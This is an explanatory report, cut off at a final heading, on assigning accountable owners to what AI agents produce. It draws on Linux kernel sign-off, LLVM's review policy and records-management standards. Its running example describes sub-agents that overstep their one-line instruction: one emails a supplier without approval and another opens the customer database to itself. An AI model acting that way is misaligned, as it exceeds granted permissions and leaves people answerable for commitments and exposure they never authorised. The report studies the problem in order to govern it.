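# Assigning a human owner to every artifact an AI agent produces

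## What it means to own an agent's output

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a mail account or a database, with limited direction from people. An artifact is anything the agent leaves behind that others may use or be affected by, such as a code change, a report, a message or a setting. Many bodies now propose that every such artifact have an accountable owner, meaning a person or organisation that must answer for it, can correct or withdraw it, and bears consequences if it does harm. In this report, "owner" refers to this accountability, not to property rights. The idea is familiar for work that people do themselves, but it is harder to apply to work done by agents.

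### One night's work

An engineer at a mid-sized retailer starts a coding agent at seven in the evening. In one line, she tells it to find out why the job that imports a supplier's price list has become slow and to fix it, and she makes no decisions after that. The agent creates two sub-agents, which each take a piece of the task and report back. By morning, the three agents have produced six artifacts. Three are code changes: a rewrite of the import job, an edit to a shared library that another team maintains, and a new set of tests. The others are a summary report, an email asking the supplier to send its dates in a different format starting Monday, and a changed access setting that lets the import job read the customer database so that one of the sub-agents could test against real orders.

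Runs like this already happen. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests (proposed code changes waiting for someone to accept them) when it stopped at 5 a.m. This is Anthropic's own account of its customers, so it can't be used to judge how often such runs go well. In the same account, an engineering manager at Garner Health had configured the agent not to approve emails or chat messages to other people by itself, which nobody at the retailer had thought to do.

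The engineer probably owns the import job, but ownership is less clear for some of the other five artifacts. The supplier received an email from the retailer and will hold the retailer to it. The team that maintains the shared library will have to live with an edit it did not ask for. The security staff have their own view of who may open up the customer database, and that is unlikely to include a sub-agent.

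### Owner, author, approver, custodian, operator

Ownership is confusing partly because several people and machines are connected to each artifact, and in everyday speech we call most of them its owner.

The engineer is the operator because she configured the agent and set it running. The retailer is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. If a platform team had scheduled the agent to run every night, that team would be the operator instead, and no individual would have given an instruction that evening.

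The agent and its sub-agents are the authors in the sense that they produced the text. Software companies record this differently. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the product documentation of four coding agents with the legal terms that govern them. GitHub names its Copilot agent as the author of a commit (a saved code change) and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, posts replies in code reviews under the person's own account, and only a label in the text marks them as machine-written. An author field is therefore weak evidence of who did the work, and even weaker evidence of who is accountable for it.

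An approver is whoever gives the go-ahead. GitHub does not let people approve pull requests they asked its agent to make, so at the retailer an uninvolved colleague would have to give the approval. The approver can also be software. Farrag and Saber describe a feature of the coding tool Cursor that automatically approves changes below a risk threshold that a user has set once. The email and the access setting had no approver.

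The custodian stores the artifact and controls access to it. For code, the custodians are the people who run the repository; for the email, they are the mail administrators. Custodians can often undo what an agent did, but they don't know why the agent did it.

Many people take owning code to mean holding its copyright. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, read fourteen policy documents from the providers of nine AI coding tools and found that providers commonly give the user whatever rights they have in the output, along with responsibility for its correctness and legality. Both OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights "if any", so the retailer may or may not hold a copyright in the new import job, but it is responsible for the job either way. Hardly anyone would seek a copyright in the access setting, although it could do the most damage of the six.

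On the morning after, the roles are as follows.

| Artifact | Author | Approver so far | Custodian | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three code changes | First sub-agent | None; a colleague must approve | Repository administrators | Yes, easily, until someone merges them |
| Summary report | Main agent | None | Document-store administrators | Yes, though people may have read it |
| Email to the supplier | Main agent | None | Mail administrators | No; the retailer can only send another |
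| Access setting | Second sub-agent | None | Security team | Yes, but not whatever the job has already read |

The table has no column for the accountable owner. Nothing in the other columns settles who that is.

### The four parts of ownership

Most writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. As quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is anyone entitled to ask, such as a customer, a manager or a court. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds standards for judging the actor and a process for calling it to account, and says that accountability exists only when all the elements are present.

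An artifact's owner has to be identifiable, be able to explain the artifact, have the power to correct it, and bear consequences if it does harm.

An owner is identifiable if someone affected by the artifact, such as the supplier confused by that email, can find out which person or organisation to contact.

Explaining is more demanding, though it does not require admitting fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy. Someone who is answerable owes reasons, and may be blamed only if those reasons fail. On this account, the engineer could answer well for a faulty import job by showing that her instruction was sensible and that she had set reasonable limits on the agent. It is much less clear what reasons she could give about the customer database, since she never considered it.

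Owning an agent's output includes having the power to correct it, which is easy to forget because people who make things by hand usually have that power. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a definition from health care in which others can call on the accountable party to "justify or change its action". Changing an action requires the right permissions. For example, an engineer may be able to withdraw an agent's code change but need the security team to reverse its change to an access setting.

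An agent cannot be its own owner because it cannot be made to face consequences as a person or company can. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that an entity is accountable only if it can be sanctioned, and argues that too much of today's AI fails this condition. An agent can explain its work on request, often well. But an employer can discipline an engineer and a court can order a retailer to pay, and neither has comparable power over an agent.

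Suppose the agent also entered the engineer's name in a metadata field marked "owner" when it changed the access setting. The field would supply only one of the four parts of ownership, by making her identifiable. It would not help her explain the change, which she would discover from the log like everyone else, or give her permission to reverse it. It also would not affect whether she bears any consequences, which depends on the retailer's rules and the law.

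An approval adds only limited information to an owner's name. Farrag and Saber point out that a stored approval shows that someone with authority took an action, but not what that person understood. A reviewer can pass the approval gate without reading the output. According to the documentation they collected, GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but has no field for the verdict.

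The other parts can also occur alone. A mail administrator has some power to correct and nothing else. A person can also face consequences without having knowledge. Under GitHub's terms, a human sets up a machine account (one that software uses in place of a person), and the account's owner remains ultimately responsible for whatever the machine does. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, even though the company also sells a feature that evaluates them for users. Critics of named ownership worry most about this last combination, in which a person is liable for a judgement that somebody or something else made.

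### Autonomy and review load

Autonomy is the amount of work an agent does between one human decision and the next. The overnight run was highly autonomous, since the agent produced six artifacts and made all the choices behind them from one line of instruction. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy similarly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They stress that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every step, and the retailer could have given the same agent less autonomy by telling it to stop before sending any email.

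Work is a better unit than time here, although time is easier to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that a faster model does the same work in fewer minutes, so elapsed time can understate the change. The trend has continued. By August, automated checks had replaced most permission prompts by default, and Claude Code was working nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck.

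Review load is the number of artifacts one owner has to answer for in a given time. If an owner starts *d* runs a day and each leaves *a* artifacts, the load is *a* × *d* per day. With *T* minutes a day for checking, the owner has *T* / (*a* × *d*) minutes per artifact. If the engineer has 90 minutes and each overnight run leaves six artifacts, she has 15 minutes per artifact after one run but only five after three parallel runs.

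Greater autonomy raises *a*. In principle *d* could fall to compensate, but people whom agents no longer interrupt tend to start more agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. (The count also misses size. An agent could pack the whole night into one enormous code change, and the load would drop to one without anyone's morning getting easier.)

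AI companies already produce large volumes of work with AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but that matters less for review load, since somebody has to answer for the extra lines whether or not they were worth writing. The growth is not limited to code. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

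Ordinary firms have seen a smaller rise. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared early adopters of coding agents with later adopters and non-adopters, using data from 718 firms up to March 2026. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews also took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. The 23% is an average over whole firms, including staff who barely used the tools, so the load on heavy users has presumably risen by much more.

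The more artifacts an owner is responsible for, the less they know about each one. People who write something themselves learn why it is the way it is by making the choices. When an agent makes the choices, the owner has to reconstruct them afterwards from the code, the logs or the agent's summary, which also has to be checked. Each additional artifact leaves less time for this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the result calls for some caution. But *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) summarises a similar account from the team behind Claude Code, who say that Claude writes roughly 90% of the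 code and nobody holds a complete mental model of it. At the limit, owners approve artifacts without any examination that could have led them to refuse.

Experienced developers differ on how much an owner needs to know. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examined what four of them have written about working with agents, and all four keep ownership of the outcome with the human. Armin Ronacher holds himself responsible for every line. Peter Steinberger reads little of the code and concentrates on how the system fits together, which the study interprets as system-level ownership. A developer using Steinberger's approach can handle a rising load far better, but would quite possibly have missed the access setting.

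### Five views

Different fields have produced five views of how to assign owners. One, modelled on open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, is that a named person should sign for each artifact before others rely on it. Records managers would make the organisation the owner and have it keep records good enough to prove what happened and on whose authority. A third view comes from software supply chains and uses a machine-readable list of components and their suppliers, known as a software bill of materials, so that whoever finds a faulty part can trace its origin. A newer proposal gives the agent, instead of the artifact, an identifier linked to a responsible principal. The fifth view is that, under any of the other four, a named owner with little real control is only a formality until something goes wrong, and then becomes a scapegoat.

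They differ on whether a person or organisation can really explain and correct work that it did not do and may not have read. If it can, the remaining problems are the practical ones of choosing the right owner and keeping the work linked to that owner. If it cannot, then as agents become more autonomous, assigning an owner does little more than determine who takes the consequences.

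## The case for a named person who signs for each artifact

Open-source projects accept work from strangers they cannot discipline and often could not find. The Linux kernel project has dealt with this since 2004 by having each contributor sign off on what they send. A sign-off is a named person's recorded statement that they vouch for an artifact in some stated respect. People who want to extend this practice to AI agents see little need for a new theory of ownership. They think any tool can produce the work, as long as a person who understands it signs for it before anyone else has to rely on it, and answers for it afterwards.

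### What a kernel signature certifies

The year before the Linux kernel introduced sign-off, the company SCO had gone to court over code it said Linux had taken from it, and the project had no systematic record of who had contributed what. Contributors propose changes to the kernel as patches, usually sent by email, and maintainers each look after one part of the kernel and decide what goes into it. CESNET's *Signed-off-by* reproduces the kernel project's explanation that sign-off makes it easier to track who did what when a patch passes through several layers of maintainers.

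To sign, a contributor adds a line at the end of the patch's description with the words "Signed-off-by", a name and an email address. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text in the Linux kernel's documentation. The signer must be able to certify (a), (b) or (c), and (d) always applies:

- (a) The signer created the contribution, wholly or partly, and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence named in the file.
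- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work that, as far as the signer knows, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets the signer submit a modified version.
- (c) Someone who had certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the contribution directly to the signer, who has not changed it.
- (d) The signer accepts that the contribution is public and that the project will keep a record of it indefinitely, including the signer's name.

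Nothing here is about whether the code works. A contributor could truthfully sign a patch that crashes every machine it runs on.

A small patch from July 2026 shows how the lines build up. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, wrote a change to the documentation, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, took it into his own branch. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted it with these lines, in this order:

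| Line | Who | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | Christian Brauner | He wrote the change and may submit it: clause (a) |
| Reviewed-by | Lorenzo Stoakes, Jeff Layton, Jori Koolstra | They have read it and think it sound |
| Signed-off-by | Jonathan Corbet | He had it from someone who certified it: clause (c) |

Changes move in batches from a maintainer's branch to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decision on what goes in. Anyone who later finds a fault can read the lines from the bottom up to see whom to ask at each step. Not everybody on the list necessarily thought the change was a good idea. In the same message, Corbet wrote that he was "nervous" about applying the patch because he did not think it was his role to set policy.

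In practice, kernel developers treat a signature as more than a statement about licences. The Linux kernel's *Modifying Patches* covers maintainers who have to change a patch slightly to make it fit. On a strict reading of clause (c) of the DCO, they should send it back to the submitter, which the guide calls a waste of time. Clause (b) lets them make the change themselves, but then the submitter's name is on code the submitter has never seen, and the guide calls it impolite to make someone "endorse your bugs". It recommends that the maintainer add a line describing what they changed. This worry would make no sense if a signature concerned only the right to submit. The case for applying sign-off to agents rests mainly on this custom, which is much broader than the text of the DCO.

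### What Linux asks of people who use agents

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The kernel's rules on AI assistants first shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

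The duty to review is new, since the DCO never contained one. The DCO also does not fit agent-written code well. Clause (c) lets people pass on work by others because those others have certified it, and an agent cannot certify anything. Clause (b) requires earlier work with a known licence, which a model's output does not come with. That leaves clause (a), under which a submitter who typed one line and received a finished patch has to say that they created it at least in part. Under the kernel's rules, the submitter carries the risk that somebody else will claim copyright in the code. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported in 2025 that many developers worried about such claims, and that maintainers would have to decide on patches long before the courts had settled the matter.

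The rules also limit what an agent may do before a person steps in. An agent that finds a non-trivial bug should try to reproduce it, and stop if the bug is not real. Otherwise it should write a fix, test it and list whatever it could not test. It should then leave the result for the person to review, because "the assistant must never send anything itself". An agent can therefore work overnight on the kernel, but nobody else has to deal with the results until a human decides to send them.

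Torvalds works this way himself. In October 2026 he posted ten patches to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), which relays a report in The New Stack, Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations overlap in the wrong order. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already worked on the same bottleneck. Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, so even a very well-informed owner can sign faulty agent-written code. But the episode also went much as defenders of sign-off would hope, because reviewers had a person to take the fault to and it was clear who took over the work.

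### The dispute over the Assisted-by tag

The rules in Linux 7.0 called for a second line, Assisted-by, giving the agent and the model version. This line recorded part of how a patch was made, whereas the sign-off recorded who would answer for the patch. Within three months, kernel developers were arguing about whether to keep the Assisted-by line.

On July 1, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed removing the model's name from the tag, which he considered free advertising for software companies and of little use to anyone else. The next day Jeff Layton, one of his reviewers, proposed dropping the tag entirely. Layton's reasons, quoted by Pinchart (2026) in a reply on the kernel's mailing list, were that many people left the tag out, it advertised AI companies, and it was unclear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains several parts of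 the kernel, disagreed on every point, in an exchange quoted by Stoakes (2026). He said the project should get people to follow the rule, and he didn't care if they made up a model name. He wanted a signal that a large language model (LLM) had helped, so that he could review the patch accordingly, and said that if people lied to him about it, "that's on them".

The Linux kernel project adopted Brauner's version for a while. By September, the project's rules called only for an "Assisted-by: LLM" tag, and the wording of the paragraph on human sign-off had not changed.

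Compliance was patchy. Vlastimil Babka, whom Stoakes quotes in another message, pointed out that nobody could enforce the tag, since a submitter can deny having used a model. Corbet had heard from at least one maintainer who removed the tags before applying patches. DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, counted just over 1,200 tagged commits between September 2025 and July 23, 2026. Linux 7.3, under development that autumn, passed this total by itself. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count of 1,884 tagged changes out of 18,533, or about 10%. LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher, and Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used LLMs. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because Airlie was estimating a share of people rather than patches, but they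 suggest that a great many LLM users didn't tag their work.

On October 8, at their annual summit in Prague, the leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag. Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart still argued that the project needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds sarcastically suggested that Pinchart give up compilers, and said he expected contributors to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

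Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, so headlines saying that developers no longer have to declare AI use go a little too far. The summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. A cover letter helps whoever reviews the patches that week, but it is not part of each change's permanent description. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether a defect came from an LLM. That is a real loss, although nobody could have told reliably before either, when only one change in ten had a tag.

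The outcome is only partly reassuring for supporters of sign-off, even though the project stopped recording the tool and kept the person. A maintainer can see that a Signed-off-by line is missing and refuse the patch, but a missing Assisted-by tag looks the same as an honest patch without AI. The tag rule therefore depended on contributors' honesty, and many did not follow it. The duty to review all AI-generated code also depends on honesty, because a signature looks the same whether the signer spent two hours on the code or none, and reading a thousand lines is much more work than typing a tag. The comparison isn't perfect, since some people hid their AI use for fear of a backlash, which is not a reason to skip reading the code. A contributor who hasn't read the code also risks being asked about it by a reviewer, a risk that omitting a tag doesn't carry.

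### LLVM and the cost of review

That risk is central to the policy of LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers. LLVM adopted the policy after a rise in LLM-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything an LLM generated, text as well as code, before asking anyone else to look at it. They count as the author, are fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions about the work during review.

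An earlier draft had asked contributors to own their contributions. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* drops most of that wording as too vague and instead asks contributors to review their code and answer questions about it, so that none of them ends up saying "I don't know, an LLM did it". Reviewers can't see whether a contributor read the code, but they can ask why a function changed and judge the reply. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a contributor could forward the question to the model and post its answer as their own. That wastes more of the reviewer's time than an honest "I don't know" would. The final policy discourages passing feedback to an LLM but provides no way to detect it.

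LLVM justifies the policy by the effort that review takes. It calls a contribution "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. Suppose a patch is worth 20 minutes of a maintainer's time but takes 40 minutes to review. Accepting it is a net loss of 20 minutes, even if every line is correct. People sent such patches before LLMs existed, but the effort of writing one suggested that the sender might stay and become useful, so maintainers would often review whatever arrived. An agent removes most of the effort of writing a patch, but reviewing it takes as much work as before. If submitters have to read the work first, they take on some of that effort themselves and can discard weak patches before sending them.

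This is probably the best argument for sign-off, because it holds even if signers miss some bugs and don't fear punishment, as long as reading takes them some time. It is weaker inside a company, where the same employer pays for both the submitter's and the reviewer's time. A participant in the LLVM discussion made the related point that a company can dismiss employees who misuse AI, but an open-source project has no comparable power over the general public.

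The policy also bans agents that act in LLVM's online spaces without human approval, and review tools that publish comments no human has checked. Linux takes the opposite approach to reviews. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and an effort that runs several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented problems. DeVault says contributors increasingly have to respond to what Sashiko writes. The kernel's signature rule covers patches but not the bot's comments on them, although those comments also take up people's time.

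LLVM has allowed one exception, a bot that uses LLMs to maintain the files for the build tool Bazel. During the debate, one developer asked for a way to approve agents that do narrow, repetitive maintenance. Others replied that the urgent problem was people who did not understand their own submissions. LLVM's project council later approved the Bazel bot as a whole, so the human decision for those files came once, before any of the changes existed.

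### Companies and journals

Companies can require their staff to sign, but they have not settled on who should do it. GitHub does not let people approve pull requests they asked its agent to make, so a second person has to. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the connection between the outages and AI, saying none of the incidents involved AI-written code. A senior engineer may be better at spotting a dangerous change, but knows less about why the agent made it than the colleague who gave the instruction. The senior engineer's workload also grows with the number of colleagues using agents. If four engineers each start one overnight run that produces six artifacts, and one senior colleague signs for all of them, that colleague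 has 24 artifacts a day and, with 90 minutes to spend, less than four minutes for each.

Some teams at AI laboratories have given up signing for individual changes. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an internal product that a small team built with Codex. Team members may review pull requests but do not have to, and agents do nearly all the reviewing. The team is still responsible for the product, which may include changes that no person has read.

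Academic journals still require human authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors therefore vouch that their paper is right, whereas someone who signs the kernel's DCO vouches only that they are allowed to submit the code.

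### Signing for the overnight run

The three code changes at the retailer suit sign-off well. The engineer reads them in the morning, throws out what she cannot defend and signs the rest, and a colleague reviews those before they take effect. The team that maintains the shared library can refuse the edit, as a kernel maintainer could. If they ask why the import job needed the edit and she doesn't know, by LLVM's standard she should not have sent it. The summary report is not much harder to sign for, provided she checks it against the code before passing it on.

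Signing works badly for the email and the access setting, because nobody submits them for review. The supplier had the email before the engineer woke up, and the setting took effect as soon as the sub-agent changed it. If she signed for them in the morning, her signature would record that she knew about them, but it would be too late for her to refuse.

A defender of sign-off would answer that the retailer let the agent do things that Linux and LLVM forbid. The agent should have left the email as a draft and proposed the access change as an edit to a configuration file, to be reviewed like any other code. Many companies already manage their settings this way. It would have worked here, but the sub-agent would have had to wait until morning to test against real orders. Requiring signatures for more kinds of action reduces what an agent can finish overnight, and under these rules an agent can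 be highly autonomous only while its work affects nobody else.

It is also unclear what the signer would vouch for. Signing the DCO certifies the right to submit code under a licence, and an email to a supplier has no equivalent. Whoever signed the email would have to vouch that the retailer wants the new date format and can handle it from Monday. Whoever signed the access setting would have to vouch that the import job needs customer data and that they have the authority to grant access. The engineer could perhaps sign the email, but the access setting needs someone from the security team. Open-source projects have rarely had to write different statements for different signers, because most of what they accept is code that arrives through one queue.

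## The case for the organisation as owner, with records as proof

Sign-off worked badly for the supplier email and the access setting because both took effect before anyone could refuse them. Records managers, who decide what an organisation keeps as evidence of its work and for how long, hold that an organisation is responsible for whatever people or machines produce in the course of its business, whether or not anybody signed. Inside the organisation, responsibility belongs to a post, such as head of supplier pricing, and passes to whoever holds that post next. This approach requires the organisation to keep records that can prove what happened and on whose authority.

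The retailer has three of the four parts of ownership more fully than the engineer does. The supplier knows which company to contact, the retailer controls both the mail system and the customer database, and a court can order the retailer to pay. The fourth part, explaining an action, is harder, because a company can do it only if someone who works there knows the reason or the records show it. Nobody at the retailer was watching when the second sub-agent opened the customer database.

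### Posts that outlast people

The US federal government has worked out in some detail how responsibility can follow a post. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) oversees what federal bodies keep, and its *White Paper on The Capstone Approach and Capstone GRS* (2015) includes draft rules for email. Under these rules, messages people send while holding a senior post eventually go to the National Archives for good, but messages they sent before their promotion are temporary. Anyone who fills in for a senior official for more than 60 days counts as holding the post. A similar rule covers whole organisations. When a reorganisation moves a function to a new body, NARA's *Email and Electronic Messages Transfer Checklist and Instructions* (2025) makes that body responsible for all records not yet due for transfer or destruction.

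Under this model, the retailer would assign the import job's artifacts to the role responsible for supplier pricing. If the engineer left in the spring, her successor would take over the import job and have to answer for what an agent did to it the previous autumn. The successor would know even less about that night than she did, and so would need good records.

### What a record has to prove

The main international standard here is ISO 15489, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2016) defines records as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in meeting legal obligations or doing business. All six of the retailer's artifacts could be records, and so could the agent's log. A record needs four qualities to count as authoritative evidence:

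- Authenticity means that someone can prove that the record is what it purports to be, and that the purported sender sent it at the purported time. If the supplier email went out under the engineer's name, it fails this test unless another record shows that an agent sent it.
- Reliability means that people can trust the contents as a full and accurate account. Records should date from the event or soon afterwards, and come from people with direct knowledge or from systems routinely used for the work. The agent's summary report is a doubtful case, since the agent that made the choices also selected which ones to mention.
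- Integrity means that the record is complete and unaltered, and that any authorised change to it is visible and traceable. A log that the agent itself can edit does not have this quality.
- Usability means that people can find, retrieve and interpret the record within a reasonable time, and can connect it to the business that produced it. A log of several thousand commands with no link to the import job would probably fail.

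A record can have all four qualities and still document a terrible decision. They make it possible to judge the decision later.

Much of this depends on metadata, which describes a record's context. A companion standard, ISO 23081, links records to the agents that made or handled them, the business they served, and the mandates behind that business, such as a law, a policy or a grant of permission. "Agent" has a wider sense in these standards than elsewhere in this report. It usually means a person, team or organisation, although ISO adds that software can count if it routinely carries out records processes.

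The mandate would have been the most useful entry in a record of the change to the access setting. The record would also have listed the second sub-agent, the time and the import job, but the only mandate it could have included was the engineer's one-line instruction, which did not mention customer data. If the retailer's systems had refused any access change without a specific mandate, the sub-agent could not have made this one. Even a daily list of changes without mandates would have alerted someone to it by morning.

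### Tracing the summary report

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a model of provenance called PROV, which offers a more formal way to write down such links. It describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a report or a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The main relations for the retailer's summary report are as follows, in slightly simplified notation.

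| Relation | What it records |
|---|---|
| wasGeneratedBy(report, overnight run) | The run produced the report |
| used(overnight run, old import code) | The run worked from the existing code |
| wasDerivedFrom(report, sub-agents' findings) | The report draws on what the sub-agents sent back |
| wasAssociatedWith(overnight run, main agent, instruction) | The main agent carried out the run, following the engineer's one line |
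| wasAttributedTo(report, main agent) | The main agent wrote the report |
| actedOnBehalfOf(first sub-agent, main agent) | The first sub-agent worked for the main agent, as did the second |
| actedOnBehalfOf(main agent, engineer) | The main agent worked for the engineer |
| actedOnBehalfOf(engineer, retailer) | The engineer worked for the retailer |

The wasAttributedTo relation gives the author, which in this case is a machine that cannot own anything. To find an owner, a reader has to follow the actedOnBehalfOf relations upwards. In W3C's definition, a party that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The chain runs through the engineer and ends at the retailer. PROV does not specify how the two share the responsibility, so a supporter of sign-off could stop at the engineer. A records manager would continue to the retailer. (The used relation can also list ingredients,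 though software component lists do this in far more detail.)

PROV works less well when an agent exceeds its instructions. Software would normally record these relations automatically, so for the access setting it would record that the second sub-agent acted on behalf of the main agent, and so on up to the retailer, just as it would for the report. The chain would look just as complete even though nobody had authorised the change. Anyone who relies on PROV to assign responsibility therefore also needs something like ISO 23081's mandates, and a system that checks them.

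### Deciding what to keep

Besides the six artifacts, the overnight run left drafts, test results, messages between the agents and a log of every command. Keeping all of it forever would cost money and make the useful parts hard to find. Some of it probably also contains customers' personal data, because one sub-agent tested against real orders.

Records managers use the term "appraisal" for deciding what to keep. ISO describes it as the recurrent analysis of business activities and their context to identify which records an organisation needs to create and capture, and how to manage them over time. The analysis starts from the activity and its risks, so an organisation can do most of it before an artifact exists. In the retailer's case, an email asking another company to change its data is a commitment, so the retailer should keep it for as long as either side might dispute it. For the access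 setting, it should record who or what changed it, when, and which data the import job then read. The code repository already preserves the code changes, and the retailer could delete most of the drafts within days.

NARA estimates that less than 5% of federal records need permanent preservation, but federal bodies must keep the rest for some time too.

Appraisal reduces the work of handling many artifacts, because one decision can cover every email or access change that an agent will ever make. But it only determines what to keep, so a retailer could preserve all the right records without anyone checking them.

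### How the US government gave up filing email one message at a time

Federal bodies tried for years to make individuals responsible for each item. Employees had to decide whether each email was a record, how long to keep it, and whether to file a copy with a case or project. Many offices told them to print the records and file the paper. An official who handled 100 messages a day and needed 20 seconds to classify each one would spend about 33 minutes a day on filing. Employees also often did not know the retention rules well enough to apply them.

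NARA long supported printing and filing email, but the growing volume made this "untenable", according to its white paper. Valuable messages might never reach the National Archives, and others might disappear too soon or be kept far too long. Email had been in wide use for over two decades, yet NARA had received no significant amount of it in managed electronic form.

NARA's *Guidance on a New Approach to Managing Email Records* (2013) offered an alternative called Capstone, in which the account holder's post determines how long to keep every message in the account. The 2015 draft rules listed nine categories of senior officials, starting with the head of the organisation, whose mail would be kept permanently. Nearly everyone else's mail would be kept for at least seven years, a period NARA chose partly because people generally have six years to bring a case against the government. A small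 group of staff with routine administrative duties could delete their mail sooner.

Capstone relieved employees of most of the filing and relied less on their judgement. NARA also expected fewer unauthorised deletions and easier searches for lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. In exchange, it accepted that the archives would receive personal and trivial messages from senior accounts and miss some important ones from junior accounts.

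The approach spread quickly. In *Capstone update*, Baron (2019) wrote that around 200 federal bodies had adopted it or were doing so, though he had advocated for Capstone while at NARA and was writing on a software vendor's blog. Maryland State Archives' *Email Management Guidance* recommends it on the grounds that reviewing email individually "is not sustainable". In 2023 NARA extended it to text messages and several kinds of chat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Electronic Messages from High-Level Officials Through Capstone* (2023).

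There is little evidence on how well Capstone works. In NARA's *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report*, 77% of federal bodies scored as low risk for managing email, against 61% for electronic records in general. That gap would be expected if Capstone helped, but the scores are self-reported and the two sets of questions differ. The email figure had also fallen from 80% in 2022. A check of the answers found that 47% of the bodies that claimed to be using an approved Capstone schedule for messages other than email were wrong.

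Linking duties to posts also requires an up-to-date list of posts. Federal agencies must resubmit their lists at least every four years, but the Congressional Research Service found in June 2023 that the Department of Homeland Security had last resubmitted its list in 2018. This left some doubt about whose messages the department had to keep.

In *The defensible deletion of government email*, Lappin, Jackson and colleagues (2018) describe a different approach by the British government, which routinely deletes email after a set period while trying to move important messages into other systems. They predict that this will suit departments even if staff file haphazardly, provided that officials can see their own mail for long enough to do their jobs, but that it will suit wider society only if staff consistently save business email elsewhere. The same conflict of interest could arise over agents'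 logs. The retailer might have no use for the log once the import job runs quickly again, but a customer whose orders the job read might need it a year later.

Capstone is a good precedent for deciding which agent records to keep, because one decision covers a whole account, as with LLVM's approval of its Bazel bot. It is a weaker precedent for ownership in the full sense. Federal officials no longer had to classify their messages, but they had still written them and could usually explain them, whereas nobody at the retailer wrote the supplier email. An account holder's rank is also a poor guide to the importance of what an agent does, since an ordinary engineer's sub-agent changed who could read the customer database. The retailer would do better to set retention periods by each agent's permissions.

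### Prompts, outputs and logs

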